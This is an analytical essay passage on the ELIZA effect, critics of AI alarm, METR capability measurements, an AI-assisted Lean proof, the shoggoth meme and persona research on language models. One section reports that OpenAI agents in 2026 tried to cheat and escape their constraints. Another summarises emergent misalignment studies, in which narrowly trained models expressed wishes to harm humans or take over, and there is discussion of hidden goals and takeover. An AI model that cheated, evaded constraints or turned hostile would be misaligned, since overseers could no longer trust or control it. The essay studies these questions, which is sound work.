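In a 1995 essay, Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect as people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into symbols strung together by computers. *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017) collects passages from the essay. In Hofstadter's simplest example, someone thinks a cash machine is grateful for a deposit because "THANK YOU" appears on its screen.

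Hofstadter was more concerned about his own colleagues. Researchers had built a program that supposedly made an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. He found that its input was a short list of statements, including one that the pressure in a beaker was greater than in a vial. The program had no other information about pressure or water, and the words were "just empty tokens". Its designers had supplied almost exactly the ideas the analogy needed.

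Weizenbaum and Hofstadter dispelled the illusion by showing how little was inside the program. That is much harder with GPT-4. OpenAI can explain how it trained the model, but nobody can list the rules that produced a particular answer, and few people who read about next-word prediction will think they could have written GPT-4. Our inability to explain a program doesn't show that it understands anything. Bender finds talk of mysterious abilities "quite suspect" because developers infer those abilities from a limited set of tests, without a theory of how the system produces its answers.

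Dillon also thinks researchers exploit the ELIZA effect deliberately. Hofstadter called the distortion inadvertent, but he admitted that researchers describe their programs ambiguously and benefit when readers draw generous conclusions. Critics made a similar complaint in 2023, when they said warnings about extinction helped advertise the product.

### The critics' argument in full

The critics rarely set out their argument step by step, but it seems to be this:

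1. Fluent text makes people attribute understanding and intentions to a program, whether or not it has them.
2. The people who became alarmed about AI had been exposed to such text.
3. Their fear makes sense only if the program has understanding or intentions.
4. The program has neither.
5. So their fear rests on an illusion.

Critics meant different things by the fourth premise. Some denied that the machine had a mind, while others denied that it could do what it seemed able to do. No exam result can settle whether a model has thoughts or feelings, but exam results and working programs are good evidence of what it can do.

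### Critics who denied that there was a mind

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gives the best explanation of the first premise. Her 2026 article argues that people understand all language by imagining a mind behind the text, and that they do this by reflex, even when a mechanical process produced the text. For example, if a guest says "It's cold in here", the host may close the window, although the words don't mention a window, because the host infers what the guest probably wanted from what they know about each other. Modern chatbots are far more complex than ELIZA, but in her view they are still "only manipulating linguistic form", and their use of "I" strengthens the illusion. She compares the result to a parlour trick that has attracted enormous investment.

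The 2026 article is mostly about how people market and use the idea of AI. Bender had connected the illusion to catastrophe more directly in March 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause cited a paper she had written with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. That paper called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string likely words together without regard to what the words mean. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Bender, Gebru and two co-authors accused the letter of "fearmongering" and of steering attention to the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds". The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, blames AI's harms on the people and companies that deploy it.

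Part of their case concerned motives. Axbom (2023) quotes them describing the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, as aligned with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" and trillions of digital people. If that description is fair, it may explain why the institute wrote the letter. It is much weaker evidence about the motives of Bengio, who signed the letter after being surprised by what ChatGPT could do.

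Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in *Stop Treating AI Models Like People* (2023) that a chatbot contains "no inner agent with thoughts about the world". They pointed out that a model may write that it understands language and, a minute later, that it doesn't. They compared the urge to see a mind in it to seeing a face on the Moon. They also criticised Hinton for tweeting that training a model with human feedback was like parenting a "supernaturally precocious child".

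Contradictory answers are good evidence that a chatbot's statements about itself are unreliable. They are weaker evidence that it has no consistent beliefs about anything else, since people also give confused accounts of their own minds, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper (and is not Melanie Mitchell, who studied with Hofstadter), gives a fourth version of the argument. In Built In's *What Is the Eliza Effect?*, she describes a sense that there is "a massive mind and intentionality" behind a system, and says they might not be there. She is more cautious than Bender, who holds that they are absent.

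### Critics who thought chatbots less capable than they looked

In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, written in the weeks after GPT-4's release, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that people "mistake performance for competence". His point is that inferring competence from performance works well with people but fails with programs. If a colleague explains a legal contract clearly, we can safely assume that she knows whether a large table will fit in a small car. But in one of his examples, ChatGPT agreed that getting a smaller car might help to fit a table inside. When Brooks himself asked it how to fix some old software on a new type of Mac, it produced several perfect paragraphs about the previous type.

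Brooks concluded that such models cannot reason and have no model of the world. He also listed more than twenty earlier techniques, from chess programs to self-driving cars, that people had taken as signs of imminent human-level AI. He had seen enough of them disappoint to expect the next one to disappoint too. But he acknowledged the weakness of this reasoning and wondered whether he was just "a grumpy old guy who thinks he's seen it all".

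LeCun made the argument more bluntly. TechSpot quotes him saying that language models prove "you can manipulate language and not be smart", and reports that he considered them less smart than a house cat. He thought they lacked lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he dismissed existential fears as "preposterous".

LeCun also came closest to saying outright that chatbots had caused the alarm. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook's Chief AI Scientist Says LLMs Are Just a Passing Fad*, quotes him telling an audience in Paris that people imagined catastrophes because they had in mind models that "kind of spew nonsense sometimes". He agreed that those models were unsafe, but said they were not the future. This is an odd reason for calm, because if better systems will replace chatbots, the failings of chatbots are little evidence of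 how dangerous the replacements will be. His case for calm therefore depends on his separate claim that engineers will find it fairly easy to give those systems safe objectives.

Melanie Mitchell's doubts were mainly about measurement. She argued in early 2023 that a program can pass an exam written for people without having the skills the exam measures in people. A law student who passes the bar exam can usually interview a client, but it isn't safe to assume that GPT-4 can. In June 2023 she and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto, arguing against the claim that AI poses an existential threat.

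### Danger without a mind

The third premise, that fear makes sense only if the machine has understanding or intentions, is the weakest. Bostrom's and Russell's arguments require only a machine that is very good at bringing about some result, whether or not it is conscious. A chess program will take its opponent's queen if that helps it win, without disliking the opponent.

The word "intentions" therefore has two meanings in the critics' argument. The third premise is false if the word means conscious wishes, but true of the catastrophes that Bostrom and Russell describe if it means steering events towards a result. On the second meaning, the critics still have to show that AI systems can't steer events, now or later. ELIZA isn't evidence for that, since it shows only that people sometimes see intentions where there are none.

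Some catastrophes require even less of the machine. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, worries about AI systems and robots that act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks". Bruce Schneier is a security expert, and a class break is a flaw that lets an attacker defeat every system of the same type at once. An attacker who took control of every car of one model could kill a great many people even if the cars' software were as mindless as ELIZA. (Schneier signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then regretted it. He expects people to see new security risks coming long before they arrive.)

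The illusion can itself be dangerous. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in The Atlantic in May 2023 that programs which pass for human are "counterfeit people", and that they could destroy human freedom by making it impossible to know whom to trust. He compared making them to counterfeiting money and wanted it to be a crime. Dennett fully accepted the first premise and was still very alarmed. Luccioni and Marcus also warned that people who see a mind in a chatbot are easier to defraud and more likely to follow its bad medical advice. Whether such harm could reach the scale of extinction is a separate question, and Dennett's argument concerns freedom more than survival.

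### Whether the alarmed were under an illusion

The first premise is well supported. But the original ELIZA effect made people trust the program. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with it, and the psychologists wanted to use it with patients. Weizenbaum was the one alarmed, and he knew exactly how little the program understood. In the Sentience Institute's survey, too, people who attributed more mind to chatbots tended to see less risk. The critics need to explain why the same illusion would frighten scientists.

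The second premise is true of nearly everyone who follows AI, including the critics. Brooks and LeCun read the same fluent text as Bengio and Hinton, so exposure alone can't explain who became alarmed. Bengio's reasons were about capability, and Hinton's included the ease of copying what a digital network has learned, which also applies to networks that don't produce language.

Hofstadter is an awkward case for the critics, because he had defined the effect and was shaken by language models anyway. They can answer that knowing about an illusion doesn't make a person immune to it. Two lines can look unequal even to someone who has just measured them as equal. The secretary also knew she was typing to a program. But Hofstadter's long list of machines that had unsettled him began with a chess computer, which doesn't talk.

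Hinton rejected the fourth premise. In a television interview in October 2023, he agreed that language models predict the next word, but said that predicting it really well requires understanding the sentence. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle about a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that the owner should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

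Arithmetic illustrates Hinton's argument. Suppose a text contains two eight-digit numbers with a multiplication sign between them, and a model has to predict the answer. There are about eight thousand trillion such pairs, far too many for the model to have seen them all, so a model trained hard enough to predict the answers reliably would have to learn to multiply.

This shows that very good prediction sometimes requires more than copying, but not that any particular model has learned what it needs. The models of 2023 were poor at multiplying long numbers, and a model can predict much ordinary text from shallow patterns. Brooks's table and Hinton's paint are weaker evidence than what came later, because each is a single puzzle and a few puzzles can't establish how often a model gets things right.

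### Long tasks since 2023

The ELIZA effect depends on someone reading the text, so the best test of the "less capable" objection is one in which nobody has to read the text. A computer can check whether a program works by running it, and friendly wording doesn't affect the result.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold rise each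 year.

These figures bear on LeCun's argument, made in talks in 2023, that a language model's errors must build up until a long answer goes wrong, because the model writes one piece of text at a time. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would complete 69 steps about half the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A model that often finishes work that takes a person 27 hours must either make far fewer mistakes than that or repair many of them. LeCun's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed that the model could not recover from a mistake.

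The results were much less impressive on tasks that a computer couldn't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably because developers can easily reward a model for code that runs or a correct sum, but it is harder to reward it for choosing a good research question, whose value may not be clear for years.

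So Brooks's warning still applies to judgment. Someone who sees a model finish a day's programming shouldn't assume it can also decide what is worth programming.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the day METR published its report, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He works at Anthropic and found the proof with its model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains it by pretending that each whole number x is prime with probability 1 divided by its natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities predicts about 78,600 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error always stays small, at roughly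 the square root of the number one has counted up to. (Aaronson meant his title as a joke, but many people on social media took it as an insult to language models.)

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Volunteers first checked that Alpöge's theorem states the hypothesis correctly, using two separate tools to compare it with a definition that experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, so an error in one checker could not have let a mistake through. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof's 175,187 files all compiled without errors and that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard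 axioms.

The AI proof is almost the reverse of an ELIZA conversation. ELIZA's replies were easy to read but came from a very simple program. The proof is correct, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it almost unreadable, so good writing was not what convinced anyone.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows general intelligence. He gives three main reasons. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. He and Claude relied on the proof checker Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. And few other fields have anything like a proof checker. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, which didn't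 lead to much outside chess.

The first reason is fair, although Alpöge has also said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The third is probably the most important, and METR's results on judgment support it. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers ordinary questions.

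Brooks's claim that such models cannot reason is no longer tenable as a claim about what they can achieve, whatever the proof implies about general intelligence. He also predicted that originality would have to come from "some other sort of engine" attached to the model, however large the model became. Lean, which defenders of that prediction could cite, mainly checked steps that something else had to propose. Defenders could also say, correctly, that the models of 2026 are no longer simple text predictors, because developers train them to solve problems as well as to imitate writing. Someone worried in 2023 might have expected developers to do this.

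Bender may still be right that the model only manipulates form. A computer can check a formal proof without knowing what any of its symbols mean, so even this proof can't show that Claude grasps the meaning of "prime". But if she is right, manipulating form is enough to settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, and her claim gives little reassurance about what such a system could do.

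The mistakes Brooks described were real, and none of this shows that GPT-4 was better in March 2023 than he thought. A person who concluded from a conversation with GPT-4 that it could already do a lawyer's job was wrong, and the ELIZA effect may well explain the error. But Bengio was judging the direction of the research when he shortened his timeline, and developments since then have fit his view much better than that of the critics who expected a dead end.

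### Goals, control and catastrophe

Nobody has shown that a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis wants anything. Alpöge chose that problem, and METR's staff chose the tasks used to measure time horizons. Time horizons measure part of what Bostrom and Russell had in mind, because a model can't finish a long task without keeping to an objective and finding ways around obstacles. But they measure how well a model pursues an objective someone has given it, not whether it would pursue a different one when nobody was watching or whether its developers could stop it.

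The results also don't show that a model could defeat people who were trying to stop it. Taking control of a government or a power grid would mean dealing with suspicious people in unfamiliar situations, with few chances to practise and no automatic scoring. It would also take much of the judgment that models lacked in METR's tests. A person could accept every result from 2026 and still put the probability of catastrophe at 1%.

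Yudkowsky drew a much darker conclusion from the proof. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't a weapon but suggests that the company could soon make one. According to Newsroom America, another METR study from November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. On this view, models wouldn't need good judgment yet, because they could help build successors that had it.

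Calling Yudkowsky's argument an ELIZA effect wouldn't rebut it, because the argument doesn't depend on a charming conversation or on attributing a mind to the model. The argument may still be wrong, since research also involves choosing what to test, and models were bad at that.

Schneier quotes a different kind of answer from Brooks, who expected that long before any truly malevolent machine, people would meet somewhat less intelligent and belligerent ones, and before those, merely annoying ones. The OpenAI agents that tried to cheat and escape their constraints in 2026 look rather like early members of that series. If Brooks is right, people will get warnings they can act on. How reassuring that is depends on how much time passes between warnings, and Brooks was writing before anyone had measured abilities that grow tenfold in a year.

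## The picture of the shoggoth with a smiley face

The best-known picture from the alarm of 2023 shows a tentacled monster holding up a small smiling mask. The monster stands for a language model, and the mask for the friendly manner its developers trained into it. The picture fits poorly with some critics' claim that alarmed people had mistaken a chatbot for a person, because it treats the chatbot's humanlike side as a disguise. But it also hints that the model behind the disguise has plans of its own. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the friendly manner is easily lost, but has found little sign of such plans.

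### From a Twitter reply to The New York Times

Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a horror novella that H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. They are shapeless masses that grow eyes and limbs as they need them. An ancient alien species made them as slaves, and they eventually rebelled.

On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, a Twitter user wrote that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and had therefore modified it. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* records that another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude black-and-white drawing of two nearly identical monsters. One was labelled "GPT-3", and the other had a smiley face and was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on human ratings). Goujon and Ricci's history of the picture, *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, traces the monsters' outline to a creature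 from the webcomic *Homestuck*.

A more elaborate version appeared on 5 February 2023. Later that month Elon Musk posted a shoggoth that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. In March, Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used the 5 February drawing in a series of posts explaining how companies train language models. The series got nearly 700,000 views. On 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, The New York Times published Kevin Roose's article "Why an Octopus-like Creature Has Come to Symbolize the State of A.I."

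### What the parts stand for

The February drawing has a label for each stage of training. The monster's body represents pre-training on vast amounts of text. A model at this stage can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may add five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

A pinkish human face stands for supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue the same next-word training on a much smaller set of example conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. The model then tends to reply as that assistant would.

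The smiley face stands for the training on human ratings. Developers use people's rankings of replies to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies people prefer. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the chance is about 73%. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. They usually also penalise it for moving far from its earlier word probabilities, since it could otherwise learn to write strange text that scores well.

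The label on the smiley face, "cherry on top", alludes to a 2016 comparison by LeCun, one of the people in the field least worried about AI's dangers. He likened learning from unlabelled data to a cake, supervised learning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry.

The picture implies two technical claims, that the later stages of training change little except the model's manner, and that the underlying model is unlike a person. A January 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten made both when it described ChatGPT as no more advanced than earlier models, only better at hiding the same "alien nature". Lovecraft's plot adds a third claim, that the creature may turn on its makers, and each of the three needs its own evidence.

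### A warning against seeing a person

On one reading, the picture warns against anthropomorphism and counters the ELIZA effect by reducing the chatbot's friendliness to a small mask. One commenter on the Know Your Meme page insisted that such pictures were "entirely unironic attempts to communicate what these systems are", and thought that humanity was not on track to survive. Hinton compared AI to aliens who speak very good English. Both plainly feared something strange, so the argument that alarmed people had imagined a humanlike mind in the machine doesn't fit either of them.

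It is harder to say how many people the picture frightened. Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 relevant posts and found that people often used the picture to show they belonged to a community that followed AI closely. Fans put it on mugs and made soft toys of it. Many of them had probably read about the danger already, so the picture may have expressed their worry more than caused it. The picture gave people something to imagine, which Carlsmith had lacked, but it isn't evidence about how language models work.

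### A monster with intentions

On the other reading, the picture is still anthropomorphic, because it only replaces a human mind with a monstrous one that has human intentions, like those of a slave waiting to rebel. The mask also suggests that the shoggoth wants to deceive, as someone who holds up a mask usually does, but the developers made the mask and fitted it.

*Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) describes how a friend of Roose's in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth" after Bing's chatbot told him it wanted to be "free" and "alive". But the wish for freedom is very common in human writing, and fictional robots often express it, so the friend had taken very human text as a glimpse of something inhuman.

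The first reading fits the drawing's origin better, since it was made in response to a complaint about people making GPT-3 easier to accept, but the second fits much of its later use. A person can also hold both views, rejecting the idea of a friendly mind while believing in a hostile one.

### Markets and bureaucracies as shoggoths

Farrell, a political scientist, and Shalizi, a statistician, accepted the comparison of language models to monsters, but argued in an essay in The Economist in June 2023 that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of the same kind. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) gives a longer version of the argument. A company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what lithium costs. The price condenses more knowledge than any one person could hold. Bureaucratic categories similarly condense knowledge for governments,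 and language models condense written text. None of these systems has desires, but all of them are useful, sometimes cruel and too large for anyone to grasp.

In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi compares language models to library catalogues. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and a co-author call it a category error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

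Their comparison is a good corrective to the image of AI as a rebellious slave. It is less reassuring about danger, because markets and states have done enormous harm without hating anyone. Farrell writes that machine-learning systems won't rise up "any more (or any less)" than markets and bureaucracies already have. But markets and states need human beings to operate, an important difference that Shalizi's post mentions. A government that orders a massacre needs people to carry it out, and they can refuse. AI agents that write and run their own programs need far fewer people. The library catalogue was a reasonable comparison for GPT-3, but it fits such agents poorly.

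### Masks all the way down

Some people who worry about AI safety also objected to the picture. Lambert, in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture for a course on post-training, describes a March 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The user who posted it asked whether there was any evidence of a "real identity" inside a language model, or whether it could be just a pile of masks. One commenter had always assumed it was masks all the way down, and joked that this was why the shoggoth had so many eyes. The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting.

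Gwern is right that there is something behind the smiley face, but it needn't have goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a range of possibilities. At one end is the shoggoth, an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other end, the model is like an operating system running a simulation in which the assistant is a character, and any goals belong to that character. In between is a simple mechanism that selects the character, perhaps favouring whichever one keeps the user talking.

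Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, lean towards the idea that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

### Narrow training and broad hostility

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide the most striking evidence that the mask is thin. Marks and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with security flaws when users had asked for ordinary code. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Training a model to give wrong medical answers can have a similar effect.

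Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. Suppose a model initially treats the Assistant as 99% likely to be honest and 1% likely to be malicious. An honest programmer introduces a serious flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one 90% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability of malice rises to about 48%, and after two it is about 99%. Training doesn't literally follow this arithmetic, but the comparison implies that insecure code is no sign of malice if the user asks for it. Researchers have confirmed the resulting prediction that training on the same code with such requests doesn't make the model broadly hostile.

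The explanation also covers a harmless case. Models trained to use archaic bird names began giving the number of US states as 38, as it was in the late nineteenth century. They seem to have learned to answer more generally as if they were in that period.

Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in the versions made hostile by this kind of training. Adjusting the pattern increased or reduced the hostility. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in its pre-training text. Anthropic has found similar patterns for other character traits and calls them persona vectors.

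These results support the first claim behind the picture, since a small amount of narrow training can undo much of the Assistant's good behaviour. They count against the idea that the behaviour underneath must be incomprehensible, because what emerged resembled an ordinary villain, though a capable system that acts like a villain is still dangerous. They don't show that an ordinary chatbot is secretly hostile, because the researchers had to train the hostility in.

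### The Assistant among other characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps the characters that three openly available models can play. The researchers told each model to act as each of 275 characters, asked every character the same 240 questions, and averaged the model's internal activity over that character's answers. They also recorded the activity when the model behaved normally. Each average is a long list of numbers, so the researchers could calculate the direction in which the characters differed most. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were at one end, and ghosts, bards and a leviathan were near the other. The ordinary Assistant was close to the consultants' end.

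Lu and colleagues pushed two pre-trained models that had not yet been trained as assistants along this direction, and the models wrote more like therapists and consultants. The Assistant therefore seems to have developed largely from helpful people in the training text, which counts against drawing it as a human face stuck on an inhuman body.

Pushing the finished models the other way made them drop their usual identity. When one model was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it ordinarily gave its own. After a push, it called itself Alex Carter and mentioned more than a decade of experience. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Models can learn that style from human writing too, and the researchers' list of roles included the leviathan, so the prose need not come from a shoggoth, though someone who saw only the prose might think it did.

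Models also drifted without any such push. In conversations with AI programs playing the user, the models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or editing, but moved away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature, as Roose had pressed Sydney. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. They could hold two of the models closer to it by keeping the internal activity within its usual range, which cut harmful replies to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

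The Assistant may also be more than a mask. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a small Google model's ordinary replies with its replies as a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and with stories it wrote. They broke its internal activity into separate features and kept those that distinguished the settings. Across three layers of the model, its ordinary replies shared 98 of these features with the role-play and only 12 with the stories. So when this model plays a dog, much of the Assistant is still active. All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, which may work differently.

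### Whether anything underneath has goals

The third claim, that the model has hidden aims, has the least support. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated them as part of a computer file and filled in the rest. A model with hidden aims might have done something more purposeful without that formatting, although a cautious one might not have.

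When Claude Opus 4's private reasoning was started with a phrase about its "secret goal", it continued by giving that goal as making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example from stories about AI disasters, and the model's training probably never rewarded it. The reply sounds like a confession, but it is much better evidence of what the model had read than of its goals.

Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with the idea of a neutral simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide Claude's task. Heads meant working out some dice odds, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When asked to continue the user's message, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The pre-trained version showed no such bias. Post-training had evidently given the model preferences that also affect text outside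 the Assistant's own lines, though its developers would want these particular preferences.

As companies train language models with more reinforcement learning, the models could acquire goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues consider this plausible. They point out that programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without human games to imitate, so those programs' skill at pursuing a goal can't have come from human characters. But they didn't find their theory any worse at predicting language models' behaviour during 2025, when the use of reinforcement learning grew substantially.

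## What a conversation with a chatbot is evidence for

A conversation with a chatbot is good evidence of what the model can do, but poor evidence of what it would do if people let it act on its own. How much someone should change their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe after the conversation depends on what they expected beforehand, not on how striking the conversation felt.

### How much one conversation should change an estimate

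Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability after new evidence. It compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio.

In this example with invented numbers, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that human-level AI is near. They put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is near and 2% if it isn't, so their overall estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. They then have a fluent conversation with a chatbot. They think the chance of a chatbot this good was 90% if human-level AI is near and 30% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds that human-level AI is near were 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 makes them 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Their new catastrophe estimate is 0.43 × 20% + 0.57 × 2%, or about 9.7%.

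Suppose instead that the same person had followed the research and already expected a chatbot this good, with a probability of 90% if human-level AI is near and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, and the estimate rises to about 6%, even though the conversation could be identical and feel just as impressive.

| | Fluency was a surprise | Fluency was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fluent conversation, judged beforehand | 42% | 82% |
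| Catastrophe estimate beforehand | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Catastrophe estimate after a fluent conversation | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Catastrophe estimate after a poor conversation | 2.6% | 4.0% |

If someone gave a result a probability of 82%, seeing it can't multiply their probability for any claim by more than 1/0.82, or about 1.22. A large proportional increase therefore requires a surprising result. But surprise alone isn't enough, because the result may be equally unlikely whether or not the claim is true. If ChatGPT had suddenly replied in Latin, the user would have been amazed, but a fault like that is about as likely whether or not human-level AI is near.

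The conversation also changes only one of the three numbers in the illustration. Even if it made the person certain that human-level AI was near, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise only to 20%.

Because ChatGPT's fluency surprised Bengio, he had reason to change his estimate a good deal, and much more reason than someone who had expected that fluency.

### Carlsmith's losing bet

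Carlsmith was in the second position, and his essay is largely about why his feelings changed more than his explicit beliefs could justify. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and knew that much cleverer programs would come, yet when one answered him in a very human voice, his gut still reacted as if to news. Something similar happened in April 2023, when he came across a paper in which researchers had put 25 artificial characters into a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think he was living in a simulation, although a friend had predicted such simulations months earlier and he hadn't doubted the prediction. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay had a similar gut reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 but found the argument hard to follow.

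In the GPT-6 example, the person's calm estimate was 18%, but an estimate that allowed for their later reaction would have been 42%. Carlsmith points out that such a person would accept a losing bet. Before GPT-6 comes out, a buyer offers them $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. The sale goes through only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. They think the chance of catastrophe would then be 20%, which makes the ticket worth $20, so they agree. GPT-6 arrives, frightens them, and they now put the chance at 50%. They have sold for $30 a ticket that they think is worth $50. If the buyer offered to sell it back for $45, they would accept, and would be $15 poorer whether or not a catastrophe followed. (Nobody could collect after an extinction, but the bet still shows that the two estimates don't fit together.)

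### How much more worried people can expect to become

If someone trusts their future judgment, their current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Carlsmith infers that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Suppose someone whose estimate is 5% thinks there is a 60% chance that it will later rise to 10% or more. Their average future estimate is then at least 6%, even if their estimate falls to zero in every other case, so 5% is too low.

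The rule constrains extreme estimates most. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that estimate can allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever rise to 0.2%. Similarly, someone at Yampolskiy's 99.9% can allow at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 90%.

However, the *direction* of a change can be predictable. The person in the table who expected fluency had an 82% chance of becoming more worried. This is consistent with the rule because the likely rise of about 0.4 points is balanced by the unlikely fall of 1.6 points.

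Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, suggested another example to Carlsmith. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, there will be a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You should be 80% confident that you will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign and raise your estimated chance of dying to 10%.

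Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, is in much the same position. They can expect to become somewhat more worried as AI improves, and this doesn't show that their original estimate was foolish. But the missing sign justifies raising the passenger's estimate only from 8% to 10%, and a jump to 50% would need some other reason, such as the sound of a waterfall.

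Carlsmith doesn't want people to defend an old estimate just to look consistent. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it. By his rule, he should have considered such a large increase less than 50% likely, and he thinks he may simply have been wrong. He also finds that his worry varies from day to day. Grace suggests this happens because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If she is right, an evening with GPT-4 could raise someone's estimate by reminding them of arguments they already knew, and the estimate should fall again when they remember the counterarguments.

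### Whether to trust the later self

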